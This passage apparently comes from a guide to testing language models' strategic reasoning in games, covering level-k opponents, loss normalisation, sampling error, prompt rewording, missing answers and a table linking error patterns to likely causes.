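AI 2 and AI 3 lose the same amount for different reasons. AI 2 expects people to reason more deeply than they do, so it needs better information about them. AI 3 already predicts people perfectly, so more human data would not help it. AI 4 underestimates how deeply people reason, which leads to a smaller loss in this game.

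In equilibrium, a player here requests 49, 46, 43 and 40 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. An AI that did this would have a perfect equilibrium score but earn 51.4 points on average, 3.6 fewer than AI 1. To combine games with different stakes, the tester can divide each loss by the gap in points between the best and worst actions, which is 6 here.

With only 100 people, the 3-point lead of requesting 43 over requesting 46 has a standard error of about 2.2, so 46 could be the better request. Using the same data to pick the best request and measure its lead also makes every AI look worse than it is. The tester should use half of the people to pick the best request and the other half to calculate the payoffs.

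As in tests of people, testers learn more from many different games than from many repetitions of one. Zhang and Sarkar ran each prompt 20 times, and the margins of error for each model's accuracy became about four times as wide when they accounted for the similarity of those repeats. For programs that make noisy moves, the tester should calculate the best reply from the programs' actual move probabilities, which avoids the marking problem described above.

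A single round can't show whether the AI learns, so the test should also include repeated play. Some of the programs should change level halfway through, and the tester should plot the AI's loss in each round. If the AI adapts, its losses will jump after the change and then fall. The repeated rounds should also include people, because they may learn to exploit an AI that did well in the first round.

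The tester should also write several versions of each game, renaming and reordering the actions and changing the story while keeping the payoffs the same. If the prompt states a level, the tester should use both words and numbers at every depth, so that the effect of a change in wording isn't mistaken for a limit on reasoning.

Tests should count missing answers separately. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had to correct its first release against the raw records, and warns that reasoning models can silently use up their output limit. Without a separate category, the resulting empty answers would look like bad strategy.

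The pattern of errors across these versions points to the cause:

| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Wrong reply even when the prompt states the opponent's move | The AI can't work out a best reply |
| Right reply to a stated move, but regularly one level off when given a level | It miscounts the steps |
| Picks 8 at level 4 of the ring game | It continues a number pattern |
| Does well in a famous game and gives the same answer after the payoffs change | It is recalling the game |
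| Right when told the level, but poor predictions from past moves | It misreads opponents |
| Good predictions, but choices that don't fit them | It doesn't act on what it predicts |
| Same choice against opponents who call for different replies | It has a fixed depth |
| Different choices when only the names or order change | It is reacting to the wording |

The tester also has to repeat the testing for each new version of the model, since *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* found that newer versions did not always improve on older ones.
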